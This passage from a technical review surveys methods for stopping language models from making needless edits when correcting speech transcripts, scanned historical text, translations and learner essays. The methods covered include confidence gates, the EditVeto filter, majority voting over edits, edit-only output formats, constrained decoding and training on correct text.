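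The method closely resembles the tuning of the essay prompts. In both, a language model studied scored mistakes and kept a new rule only if it improved the score. Yang and colleagues tested each rule on separate recordings, whereas Karpo and Chernodub tested rules on the same development essays they used to find the mistakes. Both processes produced many rules about what not to change, such as MiniMax-M3's rule to "keep the verbatim ASR token". A general request for restraint may therefore work less well than a short list of the specific changes a model tends to get wrong. However, someone must first correct a sample of transcripts by hand, following the right convention, so that the model has mistakes to learn from.

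### Essay prompts and spoken language

The essay prompts would not suit most transcripts. Their list of error types includes subject-verb agreement, so a model that followed it would change "we was" to "we were" in the clinic sentence. The list omits confusions between words that sound alike, such as the one that turned "shut" into "shot". A list for transcripts would need to allow changes to misheard words and names while protecting dialect, repetitions and fillers if the convention requires them.

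Missed errors also have a different effect in a transcript. Suppose a plain request leads a model to repair 40% of the wrong words and damage 2% of the right ones, as in the earlier example. If a minimal-edit rule reduced both rates by the same proportions as in Claude Opus 4.6's essay corrections, repairs would fall to 24% and damage to 0.7%. The table shows the resulting WER, ignoring added words.

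| WER before correction | After a plain request | After a minimal-edit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

These figures are only illustrative, since none of these studies compared the two prompts on the same transcripts. They suggest that a strict rule would help when the recogniser was already accurate, but could leave more errors uncorrected in a poor transcript than it prevented.

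## Can unwanted edits be filtered out afterwards?

A filter can remove many of a model's unwanted edits without changing the model, although it usually removes some good edits too. Such a filter, or edit gate, can work before correction by selecting the text that the model may change, or after correction by comparing the model's version with the source text and selecting the edits to keep.

### Correcting only the uncertain sentences

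Many speech recognisers can give each word a confidence score, based on the probability they assigned to it. In *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems*, Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024) used these scores to avoid sending the language model sentences that were probably correct. Three sizes of Whisper transcribed audiobooks, and the January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 corrected the selected sentences. One rule sent a sentence for correction if its average confidence was below 0.95, and another did so if its least certain word scored below 0.7. The table shows the second rule's results on the clearer recordings.

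| Whisper model | Sentences sent for correction | WER before | WER after GPT-3.5 | WER after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 86.6% | 8.13% | 6.55% | 5.65% |
| Medium | 64.3% | 4.27% | 3.42% | 3.54% |
| Large V3 | 53.0% | 2.78% | 2.86% | 3.21% |

Although the gate withheld nearly half of the sentences from the models, correction still raised the word error rate (WER) for the most accurate recogniser. All the new errors must have been in the sentences that the gate let through. The gate was least effective on the transcripts that most needed protection, since changing the sentence-level threshold in earlier trials with Large V3 had made little difference to the WER.

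A gate that works on whole sentences also doesn't protect the correct words in an uncertain sentence. Naderi and colleagues tried to protect them by listing the low-confidence words in the prompt and telling GPT-3.5 to correct only those. On a development set transcribed by Whisper Tiny, this lowered the WER from 8.51% to 7.55% at best, while correcting every sentence without a list lowered it to 6.65%. Even when the threshold was so high that nearly every word was on the list, the result was worse than with no list, so the more complicated prompt may have hurt the results as well as the restriction.

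### Showing the model the confidence scores

A softer approach is to give the model the confidence scores and let it choose what to correct. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to do this on 130,000 transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease. They included a score after each word, as in "HOW[1.00] MANY[0.85] RAFELLES[0.61]", where the correct text was "HOW MANY REFILLS". They also told the model in the prompt that words with lower scores were more likely to be wrong.

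The researchers also trained a version without the scores. They used it first to correct every transcript, then to correct only the transcripts with at least one word below a confidence threshold. The last row of the table comes from TORGO, a separate collection of speech from people with conditions such as cerebral palsy.

| Speech | Uncorrected WER | Correct everything | Correct below a threshold | Scores in the prompt |
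|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, shared scripts | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 4.95% |
| Parkinson's, individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.87% | 9.48% |
| TORGO | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.73% | 10.58% |

All three methods did well on the shared scripts, probably because many of the same sentences were in the training data. On TORGO, the model without scores almost doubled the WER. Including the scores prevented this, but the WER was only a quarter of a point lower than for the unedited transcripts.

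Even that small gain depended on how the researchers calculated the scores. They tried 12 methods, and the table shows the best one for each kind of speech. On TORGO, seven of the 12 gave a lower WER than the uncorrected transcripts. When the transcripts came from Whisper rather than the recogniser used in training, only one of the 12 did, and the worst raised the WER from 8.64% to 15.40%. A user would need some correct transcripts to compare against to find a method that works.

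Hernandez and colleagues also counted how often the model with scores edited an utterance and how often the edit helped. They split the utterances in each collection into those above and those below that collection's average confidence.

| Speech | Confidence | Edited | Improved | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, shared scripts | Low | 74.7% | 63.8% | 4.9% |
| | High | 20.3% | 17.5% | 1.7% |
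| Parkinson's, individual and spontaneous | Low | 53.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| | High | 18.5% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| TORGO | Low | 30.9% | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| | High | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

The model did less harm to high-confidence utterances, mainly because it edited fewer of them. Its edits to them were not much more reliable. At both levels of confidence, it made about two improvements for every harmful correction, in the individual and spontaneous speech as well as on TORGO.

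In one of the paper's examples, a speaker asking about a share price said "WHAT APPLE TRADING AT", and the recogniser wrote "WHAT APPLE TRAINED AT". The model without confidence scores fixed "TRAINED" but also changed "WHAT" to "WHAT'S", which is more standard grammar but not what the speaker said. With the scores, the model fixed "TRAINED" and kept "WHAT", which had a confidence of 0.99.

In another example, the model without scores replaced the correct word "TEASED" with "ASKED", while the version with scores left it unchanged. The model without scores may have made this error because forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in its training data and forms of "tease" only seven times.

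Confidence scores can also be higher for wrong words than for correct ones. In the share-price example, the wrong word, "TRAINED", scored 0.96, while the correct words "APPLE" and "AT" scored 0.93 and 0.94. A gate that allowed changes only to words below 0.95 would have kept the error and allowed changes to the two correct words. The model probably found the error from the context, with little help from the scores.

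### Recognisers that are confidently wrong

Such cases are common in noisy recordings. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added speech-like noise to 400 recorded sentences and counted how often the medium-sized English version of Whisper gave a wrong token a confidence of at least 0.7. This happened for 10% to 20% of all tokens when the noise was much louder than the speech, and still for 5.0% when the speech was clearly louder.

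The scores also separated right tokens from wrong ones poorly. Huo and colleagues measured this at the threshold where the scores misclassify equal shares of both. Even in the best conditions, that share was about 25%. A gate set at this threshold would block correction of about a quarter of the errors and leave about a quarter of the correct text open to editing. If each token were a word, a 1,000-word transcript with 50 wrong words would have about 275 words open to editing, and only about 38 of them would be wrong.

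Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match how often the recogniser is right, only partly solves this. Huo and colleagues trained a small network to lower suspiciously high scores. In loud noise, it reduced the share of tokens that were both wrong and confident from 11.1% to 6.6%. The new scores matched the recogniser's accuracy better on average, but they were almost no better for choosing which words to open to correction, with the equal error rate falling only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

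### Judging the edits instead of the words

A gate after correction can use the proposed change as well as the original word. The simplest version would keep the edits that the correcting model was most confident about, but a model's confidence in its own edits can be a poor guide. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found this in *Confident but Wrong* with models trained to correct machine translations from English into Sinhala.

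They penalised a small Gemma 3 model for departing from the draft. On literary texts, the model's unrestricted edits raised the number of changes needed to match the reference from 24.98 per 100 words, the figure for the unedited drafts, to 25.85. Relaxing the penalty where the model was confident gave figures between 25.32 and 25.72. A uniform penalty did best, but it only brought the figure back to 24.98. The model had learned from human edits that mixed corrections with stylistic changes, which may be why its confidence did not distinguish between them.

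EditVeto, which Fonseca Cacho (2026) introduced in *Rewrite, Then Veto* in November 2026, uses a separate model to judge the edits. Fonseca Cacho designed it for scanned historical text. It works in five steps:

1. A language model, the rewriter, receives the whole text and returns a corrected version.
2. A program aligns the two versions character by character, using the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other.
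3. The program groups neighbouring differences into edit blocks. A block ends where the two versions match again.
4. The gate, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, scores each block. The score is an estimate of the probability that the edit brings the text closer to the original page. The gate receives the proposed replacement, about 60 characters of the source on either side, and some statistics such as the length of the block.
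5. The program keeps blocks that score about 0.5 or higher. It restores the source text in all the others.

To train the gate, Fonseca Cacho had two Qwen3 models rewrite 2,402 texts with known correct versions. Applying each block to the source on its own showed whether it raised or lowered the error rate. This produced about 160,000 examples of helpful and harmful edits. The examples exclude edits that didn't change the error rate, such as changes to punctuation.

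Suppose an old page has "The musick was heard at the publick house", and the recogniser misreads two letters to give "Tbe musick was heard at the publick houfe". The rewriter returns "The music was heard in the public house". The table shows the five edit blocks with invented scores.

| Source | Rewrite | Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbe | The | b becomes h | 0.98 | Keep |
| musick | music | k removed | 0.08 | Restore |
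| at | in | both letters replaced | 0.12 | Restore |
| publick | public | k removed | 0.09 | Restore |
| houfe | house | f becomes s | 0.96 | Keep |

The final text matches the page. The source had two wrong characters, both misread letters. The full rewrite corrected them but introduced four wrong characters by modernising two words and replacing a third.

Fonseca Cacho also proves that the errors in the final text cannot exceed the number of errors in the source plus the number of character changes between the two texts. In the example, the source had two errors and the gate let through two changes, so the final text could have had at most four errors. Without the gate, the rewriter's six changes would have raised the limit to eight.

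The same limit applies to any editor that makes the same number of changes, and the gate helps by reducing that number. The proof does not guarantee that the text improves. It also measures change in characters rather than meaning, so an accepted edit could delete "not" and reverse a sentence's meaning while using only a few characters of the limit.

### How well EditVeto worked

Fonseca Cacho tested the gate on the eight test sets from the HIPE-OCRepair competition. The gate's training data included nothing from two of the five rewriters, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-72B. The error rate is the character match error rate, which was 2.26% before correction.

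| Rewriter | Error rate, no gate | Error rate, with gate | Preference score, no gate | Preference score, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.84% | 1.53% | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.46% | 1.19% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 1.40% | 1.14% | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.58% | 1.16% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.49% | 1.06% | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The gate improved both scores for all five rewriters. Its benefit was clearest on the cleanest German books, where only 0.40% of the characters were wrong at the start. Without the gate, all five rewriters raised the error rate on these books, with Mistral raising it to 1.48%. With the gate, the error rate was between 0.28% and 0.34% for four of them and 0.40% for Qwen3-8B.

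The gate also removed good edits. On one set of French newspapers, it raised the error rate for four of the five rewriters. A perfect gate would have roughly halved the error rate there for three of them, so the gate had rejected many good corrections.

Fonseca Cacho found a similar pattern when applying the gate to the published competition entries. It improved the results of three of the four teams, most of all those of Zakaria-ENSIAS, whose error rate fell from 2.09% to 1.21%. But it raised the winning entry's error rate from 0.50% to 0.65%. The winning model made few bad edits, so most of the edits the gate rejected were good.

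The same filter can help one rewriter and harm another, depending on what share of their edits are good. Suppose a filter rejects 80% of bad edits and 5% of good ones. If a rewriter makes 1,000 edits and 700 are good, the filter removes 240 bad edits and 35 good ones. If 980 are good, it removes 16 bad edits and 49 good ones.

Even so, the winning entry's preference score rose, mainly because the gate removed needless edits from the cleanest German pages. A library that cares most about never making a page worse might still want the gate.

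A lower threshold might suit an accurate rewriter better, since the gate would reject only the worst-looking edits. But varying the threshold by language, amount of editing or a measure of the rewriter's confidence gave Fonseca Cacho no better results than using a single threshold.

Later tests with stronger rewriters fit this explanation. A retrained gate lowered the error rate by 0.43 points for Qwen2.5-72B, but by only 0.11 to 0.21 points for models trained to correct scans. For a trained version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the gate lowered the error rate only from 0.72% to 0.71%, although it raised the preference score from 0.89 to 0.93. Gates may therefore become less useful as correctors improve, unless the gates improve too.

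### Why locating the errors is not enough

If a program could find every error, the safest approach might be to have the model replace only the wrong words. Fonseca Cacho tested this by giving Qwen3-8B the exact locations of the errors, taken from the correct texts. The model received one marked span at a time, with about 300 characters of context on either side, and returned a replacement.

This raised the error rate on the development texts from 2.75% to 5.62%, which is worse than making no corrections. Of the 13,167 marked spans, the program rejected 5,229 replacements for being too long or in the wrong format, and the model repeated the error in another 4,677. It changed the remaining 3,261, but only 331 matched the correct text. In 970 cases it returned the original error plus words copied from the text that followed.

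When the same model, Qwen3-8B, rewrote each whole text, the error rate was 2.47%. Undoing its edits outside the marked errors lowered the rate to 2.29%. The model therefore did better when it rewrote freely and its edits were filtered afterwards. This test used one small model and one prompt, and many of the failures came from not following the format, so a stronger model might manage the replacements well.

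A second comparison depends less on that format. On the same development texts, Mistral-Small-24B had an error rate of 2.51% without a gate. A filter given the exact locations of the errors lowered it to 1.95%, but the trained gate, which was not given the locations, lowered it to 1.33%. The trained gate also did better for the other four rewriters. An edit can be in the right place and still be wrong, as when a model replaces a misread name with another wrong one. This suggests that a gate before correction would still be seriously limited even with better confidence scores.

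### Keeping the edits that recur

Another way to judge an edit is to see whether the model makes it again. Goto and colleagues do this with edit-level majority voting, which they published in May 2026. The model corrects the same sentence eight times, with enough randomness for the versions to differ. ERRANT lists the edits in each version, and a program counts how many versions contain each edit. The program then corrects the source text using only the edits that appear in at least a chosen number of versions.

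For example, a model might correct "um we was told the clinic shot in March" in three ways:

- "um we were told the clinic shut in March"
- "we were informed the clinic shut in March"
- "um we were told that the clinic closed in March"

| Edit | Votes |
|---|---|
| "was" becomes "were" | 3 |
| "shot" becomes "shut" | 2 |
| "shot" becomes "closed" | 1 |
| "told" becomes "informed" | 1 |
| "um" removed | 1 |
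| "that" added | 1 |

If an edit needs two votes, the result is "um we were told the clinic shut in March". Voting fixes the recognition error and removes the optional changes, because the model phrased those differently each time. Picking the best of the three versions would not always work as well, since every version may contain a needless edit. On the website text described below, choosing the version that agreed best with the others raised F0.5 by at most 0.6 points over a single correction.

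Goto and colleagues' hardest test of the method was on CWEB-G, a collection of English website text with few errors. They chose how many votes to require for each model and collection by trying the options on separate development texts. For CWEB-G, requiring all eight votes worked best for all three models.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% to 37.9% | 61.5% to 33.1% | 22.9 to 36.9 |
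| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4% to 40.8% | 63.9% to 52.1% | 33.0 to 42.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.0% to 42.0% | 53.5% to 46.8% | 38.5 to 42.9 |

For every 1,000 edits that the annotators made, Llama's unmatched edits fell from about 2,490 to 540, and its correct edits fell from 615 to 331. This trade-off is worthwhile if a needless change does much more harm than a missed error, but not for somebody who wants the errors fixed.

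Llama sometimes followed its correction with irrelevant material, such as another invented exercise, and voting deleted this because it differed between versions. Such additions are not over-correction in the usual sense, so the gain in precision probably overstates how much voting reduced needless changes to the text itself.

Voting helped most on text that needed few corrections. On a German collection with many errors, it lowered F0.5 by 0.7 to 6.8 points for all three models tested. Czech was an exception, since voting raised scores there even though the text had many errors. Users can keep more of the corrections by requiring fewer votes.

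### Missed errors and shared mistakes

Neither EditVeto nor voting can add a correction the model never proposed. If a recogniser writes "see you soon" for "seizure" and the model doesn't change it, there is no edit to keep. On the scanned texts, a perfect gate, which used the correct texts to keep every helpful edit and reject the rest, would have lowered Qwen3-8B's error rate only from 1.84% to 1.34%. Nearly all the remaining errors would be ones the model had missed or had not fixed properly.

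Combining several models can partly overcome this, because one model may fix an error that another misses. Fonseca Cacho pooled the edits of four trained rewriters and set a high minimum gate score for edits that only one rewriter proposed, but a very low minimum for edits that at least three proposed. This gave an error rate of 0.69%, compared with 0.85% for the gated rewriter that had done best on the development texts. Adding repeated samples from two of the rewriters made the results worse.

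Voting also fails when a model makes the same needless edit every time. In the clinic example, "was" became "were" in all three versions, so no voting threshold would preserve the speaker's dialect. Requiring three votes instead of two would make the result worse, because it would reject the correct change to "shut", which had two votes, and still keep the unwanted change to "were".

The results on website text suggest that this is a problem. Llama's precision was 37.9% for edits that appeared in all eight versions, so about 62% of them did not match the annotators' corrections. Some of these were probably acceptable alternatives. Goto and colleagues found that edits with more votes were more often right, but agreement did not prove that an edit was necessary.

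Research on question answering has found something similar. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer in 15 samples as in its main response. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many consistent errors. A method that detects errors by measuring disagreement between samples did roughly no better than chance on the consistent errors. If needless edits follow the same pattern, voting may become less effective as models improve.

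However, the errors differed between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. This supports collecting votes from different models, though voting might help less with style than with facts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all shifted the style in the same direction when they rewrote personal stories. Three models that prefer standard grammar could likewise agree to correct a dialect.

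### What each filter requires

The methods differ in cost and in how much access they need to the recogniser or the correcting model.

| Method | Extra computing | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | None, and fewer texts need correction | Some corrected transcripts to set the threshold | The recogniser's confidence scores |
| Scores in the prompt | Training an 8-billion-parameter corrector | 130,000 pairs of recogniser outputs and correct transcripts | The recogniser's scores and a corrector that the user can train |
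| EditVeto | A small gate that scores every edit | About 2,400 corrected texts | The rewriter's output |
| Majority voting | Eight corrections instead of one | About 450 to 4,400 corrected sentences to set the number of votes | The corrector's output |

EditVeto and voting both work with commercial models that return only their output. A version of the EditVeto gate that used only the two texts did almost as well as one that also used the rewriter's probabilities. Voting is the easiest to set up but needs the most computation per text, although scores on learner essays stopped improving after about four samples. EditVeto needs more computation at the start but little afterwards. Developing the gate and training one of the rewriters took about five hours on high-end graphics processors.

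For transcripts, the choice of training or tuning data matters as much as the method. A gate learns which edits are helpful from the correct texts, so if those are non-verbatim transcripts, it will learn to accept the removal of every "um". Someone who needs verbatim transcripts would have to train the gate on verbatim ones instead. Fonseca Cacho's gate for old newspapers and books would not be a substitute.

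A text-only filter also cannot check edits against the recording, just as a text-only corrector cannot. It would have had little basis for rejecting the change from "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" that Kudryavtsev and colleagues found, and Gemini might have made the same change in most of eight samples.

Evidence from the audio would help, and Huang and Wang (2026), in *CTC-Seeded Token Edit Refinement for Non-Autoregressive Speech Recognition*, use it when choosing edits. Their specialised editing model has access to the audio, and a gate accepts an edit only if the model gives it a probability above 0.1 and the recogniser's confidence at that point is below 0.7. A missing word has no confidence score, so one version of the gate uses the lower score of the two words on either side of the gap. The confidence limit protects words that the recogniser transcribed with high confidence, but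 it also blocks corrections when those words are wrong.

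## Can a model be trained or constrained to leave correct text alone?

Researchers can make a model change less text by limiting what it can output or by training it differently. This usually raises precision, but the model also tends to miss more errors because it may still be unable to identify which words are wrong. Most of the tests used learners' essays or translations rather than speech transcripts.

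### Returning edits instead of the whole text

One option is to have the model return only its edits. A program then applies them to the source text and copies everything else, so the model cannot accidentally alter a word while recopying the text. The table shows four ways of correcting "shot" in the clinic sentence.

| Format | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Full rewrite | um we was we was told the clinic shut in March |
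| Span | 8 9 shut |
| Phrase pair | clinic shot in, clinic shut in |
| Target phrase | clinic shut in |

The span format numbers the gaps between words. Gap 0 comes before the first word, gap 8 just before "shot" and gap 9 just after it. A phrase pair gives the old and new wording with some context on each side. A target phrase gives only the new wording, and the program replaces the text between "clinic" and "in".

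*Reducing Sequence Length by Predicting Edit Spans with Large Language Models* (Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023) proposed the span format for large language models, mainly to save computation. The model returns "None" if a text needs no changes. Kaneko and Okazaki trained four models of about 7 billion parameters to use the format. Compared with training on full rewrites, this raised F0.5 on the CoNLL-2014 essays by 0.5 to 0.9 points for three models and lowered it by 0.6 for the fourth. The output was as little as 21% of the full text's length.

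One weakness of the format is that the model has to count. If it returned "7 8 shut" for the clinic sentence, the result would be "told the shut shot in March", which loses a correct word and keeps the error. The two phrase formats in *Predicting Compact Phrasal Rewrites with Large Language Models for ASR Post Editing* (Zhang, Stahlberg and Kumar, 2025) are designed to avoid this. The program discards any edit whose phrase does not match the source text, so this kind of mistake leaves the text unchanged.

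They tested the formats on audiobooks by training a version of Google's PaLM 2 to correct the output of a fast speech recogniser. The table gives the word error rate (WER) and the average number of tokens in the model's output.

| Format | WER, clear recordings | Tokens | WER, harder recordings | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.6% | | 11.4% | |
| Full rewrite | 2.7% | 20 | 6.2% | 18 |
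| Span | 3.4% | 4 | 7.5% | 5 |
| Phrase pair | 3.0% | 7 | 7.1% | 10 |
| Target phrase | 3.0% | 6 | 6.8% | 8 |

All four formats removed many errors, but the full rewrite was the most accurate. If copying errors had been a major source of damage, the shorter formats should have done better. But the utterances were short and the model had been trained on the task, so copying errors could still matter in long interviews.

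Zhang and colleagues report only total error rates, so the results do not show which format causes the least over-correction. The span format might have damaged fewer correct words than the full rewrite but also repaired fewer wrong ones. The size of the gains may also not carry over to other speech, because the recordings are of public-domain books, some of which may have been in PaLM 2's training data.

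Real conversation would also be harder for the phrase formats, because the program has to find the right place from the context words and phrases can repeat. For example, "we was" occurs twice in the clinic sentence. With three words of context on each side, the program recovered the correct text from target phrases in 99.8% of the audiobook examples, but a verbatim transcript with many repetitions would probably produce more ambiguous matches.

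These formats protect the words between the edits, but none of them limits what the model may change. It can return an unnecessary edit such as "5 6 informed that" as easily as a needed one such as "8 9 shut".

### Labelling each word

Older systems were more limited in the edits they could make. *GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020) describes the tagging system that made no over-corrections in the small 2023 comparison with ChatGPT. The system chooses one of 5,000 labels for each word: one keeps the word, one deletes it, 1,167 add a particular word after it, 3,802 replace it with a particular word, and 29 make other changes, such as turning a singular noun into a plural.

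The system treats keeping a word as one of its labels, so the researchers could make it more cautious by adding a fixed amount to that label's probability. They also had it skip sentences that seemed unlikely to contain an error. On the CoNLL-2014 essays, the two changes together raised precision from 66.7% to 77.5% and lowered recall from 49.9% to 40.2%. For every 1,000 edits the annotators made, the system's correct edits fell from 499 to 402, and its edits that didn't match the annotators' fell from about 250 to about 120.

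The fixed list of labels covered 98.1% of the errors in those essays, but it would suit speech transcripts less well. A recogniser often gets names and technical terms wrong, and GECToR cannot restore a drug name that is not among its labels. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* notes that such systems sometimes fail to make complex fluency edits that span several words. This limitation could be an advantage when the goal is minimal correction.

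### Keeping to the recogniser's candidates

Constrained decoding rules out some of the tokens a model could write next, or makes them less likely. For transcripts, the strictest version allows only the candidates on the recogniser's N-best list.

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?*, limited the final output of GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) to a speech recogniser's own candidate transcripts. The model received five candidates and one worked example and wrote its own correction, which a program then replaced with the closest candidate. They tested this on two recognisers, a small version of Whisper and a Transducer trained only on audiobooks.

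| Recordings | Recogniser | Uncorrected WER | Free correction | Closest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | Transducer | 6.90% | 6.29% | 6.24% |
| | Whisper | 7.37% | 7.18% | 7.03% |
| TED talks | Transducer | 13.53% | 10.13% | 11.96% |
| | Whisper | 3.89% | 4.96% | 4.58% |
| Short read sentences | Transducer | 23.67% | 19.35% | 21.13% |
| | Whisper | 9.03% | 8.45% | 8.53% |

The constraint helped a little on audiobooks, partly because free correction had left out words the speakers said. On the two sets where the Transducer made the most mistakes, the constraint lost much of the benefit of free correction. On the TED talks, free correction did better than the 10.71% that a perfect choice among the five candidates would have achieved. GPT-5.1 showed the same trade-off on West Frisian.

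A candidate list does not guarantee fidelity. In the Whisper results for TED talks, choosing the candidate closest to the LLM's correction still raised the WER from 3.89% to 4.58%, because some of Whisper's candidates had already dropped words, and a model that favors tidy prose can pick one of those. In one talk, the speaker says "that that blew my mind and you know it took a lot of preparation". Whisper's top candidate kept "you know", but GPT-3.5's correction matched a lower-ranked one that omitted it and added an "and".

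Using the recogniser's own scores makes that less likely. Ma, Gales and colleagues (2023), in *N-best T5*, trained T5, an older open model from Google, to correct transcripts and combined its scores with the recogniser's. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models*, give the formula for choosing among the candidates:

score of a candidate = (1 − λ) × log P(candidate | recording) + λ × log P(candidate | list)

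Each candidate's score is a weighted average of the log-probabilities from the recogniser and the correcting model, where λ is the correcting model's weight. Setting λ to 1 ignores the recogniser. Suppose the recogniser gives "loss of hair" a log-probability of −0.1 and "loss of hearing" −3.0, while the correcting model gives them −1.2 and −0.4. The correcting model alone would choose "hearing". With λ at 0.5, the scores are −0.65 for "hair" and −1.70 for "hearing", so the correct phrase is kept. The recogniser's score adds evidence from the recording, which the correcting model never receives.

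Constrained decoding worked best on speech unlike the audiobooks T5 had trained on. In the 2023 tests, free correction by T5 raised Whisper's WER on TED talks from 3.89% to 4.56%, but constrained decoding lowered it to 3.64%. On the short read sentences, free correction raised the WER from 9.03% to 9.16%, and constrained decoding lowered it to 8.14%. On audiobooks, free correction did better, with a WER of 6.39% against 6.69% for constrained decoding.

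A looser version lets the model choose any path through the recogniser's lattice, a network that joins the candidates wherever they share words. The model can then take one word from the second candidate and another from the fourth, but it still can't supply a word that isn't in the lattice. Both versions also require probabilities that many commercial services don't provide.

### Penalising departures from the draft

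A model that edits a translation has no candidate list, but it does have a draft. Wijesiri and colleagues used a penalty to pull their models back towards it, in the September 2026 study that found confidence to be a poor guide to good edits. At each step, the program adjusted the probability *p* of every possible next token:

adjusted probability ∝ *p* × e^(−λ*d*)

Here *d* is 0 if the token appears in the draft near the current position and 1 if it does not. With λ at 0, the model edits freely. With λ at 2.5, every token from outside the draft keeps only about 8% of its original weight, so the model is unlikely to use one unless its original probability was much higher than that of the draft's tokens.

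On the English-to-Sinhala literary texts, the penalty at best brought the small Gemma 3 model's output back to the level of the unedited drafts. As the researchers raised λ, the number of changes the output needed fell steadily, then levelled off there once λ reached 2.5. If the model had made more good edits than bad ones at any setting, its output should have needed fewer changes than the drafts at that setting, but it never did.

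Penalizing edits did not produce correct ones because the model made so few correct edits to begin with. Before the penalty, 5.2% of its tokens were needless edits and only 1.2% were correct ones. It gave needless edits an average probability of 0.80 and correct edits 0.81, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the needless edits also suppressed the correct ones. Another 29.0% of the tokens copied wording that the human editor had changed, and no penalty could correct those.

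The same method did improve some other translations. The table gives the changes needed per 100 words, with the penalty at the setting that worked best.

| Translations | Unedited draft | Free editing | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Sinhala, literature | 24.98 | 25.85 | 24.98 |
| English–Sinhala, poor drafts | 59.19 | 56.89 | 55.21 |
| English–Marathi | 22.93 | 22.24 | 21.73 |
| English–Tamil, news | 20.57 | 21.77 | 20.68 |

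The Marathi drafts were about as good as the Sinhala literary ones, so draft quality cannot be the whole explanation. Wijesiri and colleagues suspect inconsistent training data. About half of the human edits to the literary texts were purely stylistic, and editors treated similar passages differently, so the model had no consistent rule to learn. But retraining without the stylistic edits did not help, and the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

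This penalty would also protect a verbatim transcript poorly, because it applies to new words but not to omissions, as long as the next word the model writes is nearby in the draft. A model could skip "um" and go straight to "we" without being penalized.

### Training on text that needs no correction

Training can also teach a model to leave correct text alone. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* describes a simple method that supplements each pair of a faulty sentence and its correction with a second pair, in which the corrected sentence is both input and output. For example, a model trained to change "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat" is also trained to leave "Alice has a cat" unchanged.

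The table shows how the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 performed on the BEA-2019 development essays after training on three mixtures of learners' sentences. It also gives the share of faulty sentences in the final training set. The last column is the number of unmatched edits for every 1,000 edits the annotators made.

| Training examples | Faulty | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Unmatched edits |
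|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences only | 100% | 60.7% | 58.8% | 60.3 | 380 |
| Original mixture | 69% | 69.0% | 57.1% | 66.2 | 257 |
| With added correct pairs | 41% | 71.4% | 53.4% | 66.9 | 214 |

Keeping the correct sentences already in the data produced the largest gain. Earlier researchers often removed them because their models tended to miss errors. Adding more correct sentences reduced unmatched edits further, but it lowered recall by nearly four points and raised F0.5 only slightly.

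The study's best results came from changing the order of training. In the last stage, the model trained first on the faulty sentences alone and then on the correct ones alone. The learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, controlled how cautious the model became. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the correct sentences, precision was 73.6% and recall 48.7%. A small increase to 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised precision to 79.7% but cut recall to 24.8%, so the model corrected only about half as many errors.

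The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained with this schedule, achieved the score of 78.70 on the BEA-2019 test essays that Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched with a tuned prompt. The 9-billion version scored 77.41 with the schedule and 74.13 with added correct pairs alone. On the CoNLL-2014 essays, the larger model scored 68.89, slightly below the smaller one's 69.24. The researchers suggest that the same learning rate made the larger model too cautious.

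The added pairs would be easy to adapt to speech, because every accurate transcript can serve as both input and output. If those transcripts were verbatim, the model would train on thousands of examples in which "um" and "we was" stay unchanged. The training and test data were all written English, so how well this would work is unknown.

### Rewarding the right edits

Ordinary training gives every token in the correct answer equal weight, although most are copied from the source. Preference training, which compares a better and a worse version of the same text, has a similar problem, because when the two versions differ in a single word, the words they share can obscure that difference.

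Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction*. Their training objective still compares whole corrections, but it gives edited tokens more weight than copied ones. If one version of the clinic sentence changed only "shot" to "shut", and a worse one also changed "told" to "informed", the training signal would depend mostly on those edits and much less on "the clinic" and "in March". According to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way scored 75.91 on the BEA-2019 test essays and 70.26 on CoNLL-2014. No Gemma 2 model in the comparison scored as high on CoNLL-2014.

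Li and Wan (2026), in *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, apply a similar idea to a reward model, which compares corrections as whole sentences and token by token, again with extra weight on the edits. They report gains of 5.41 and 1.80 points over the previous best results on two Chinese collections, and find that the learned reward worked much better than rewards based on fixed rules. A simple rule was enough for code, where tests show whether a fix works.

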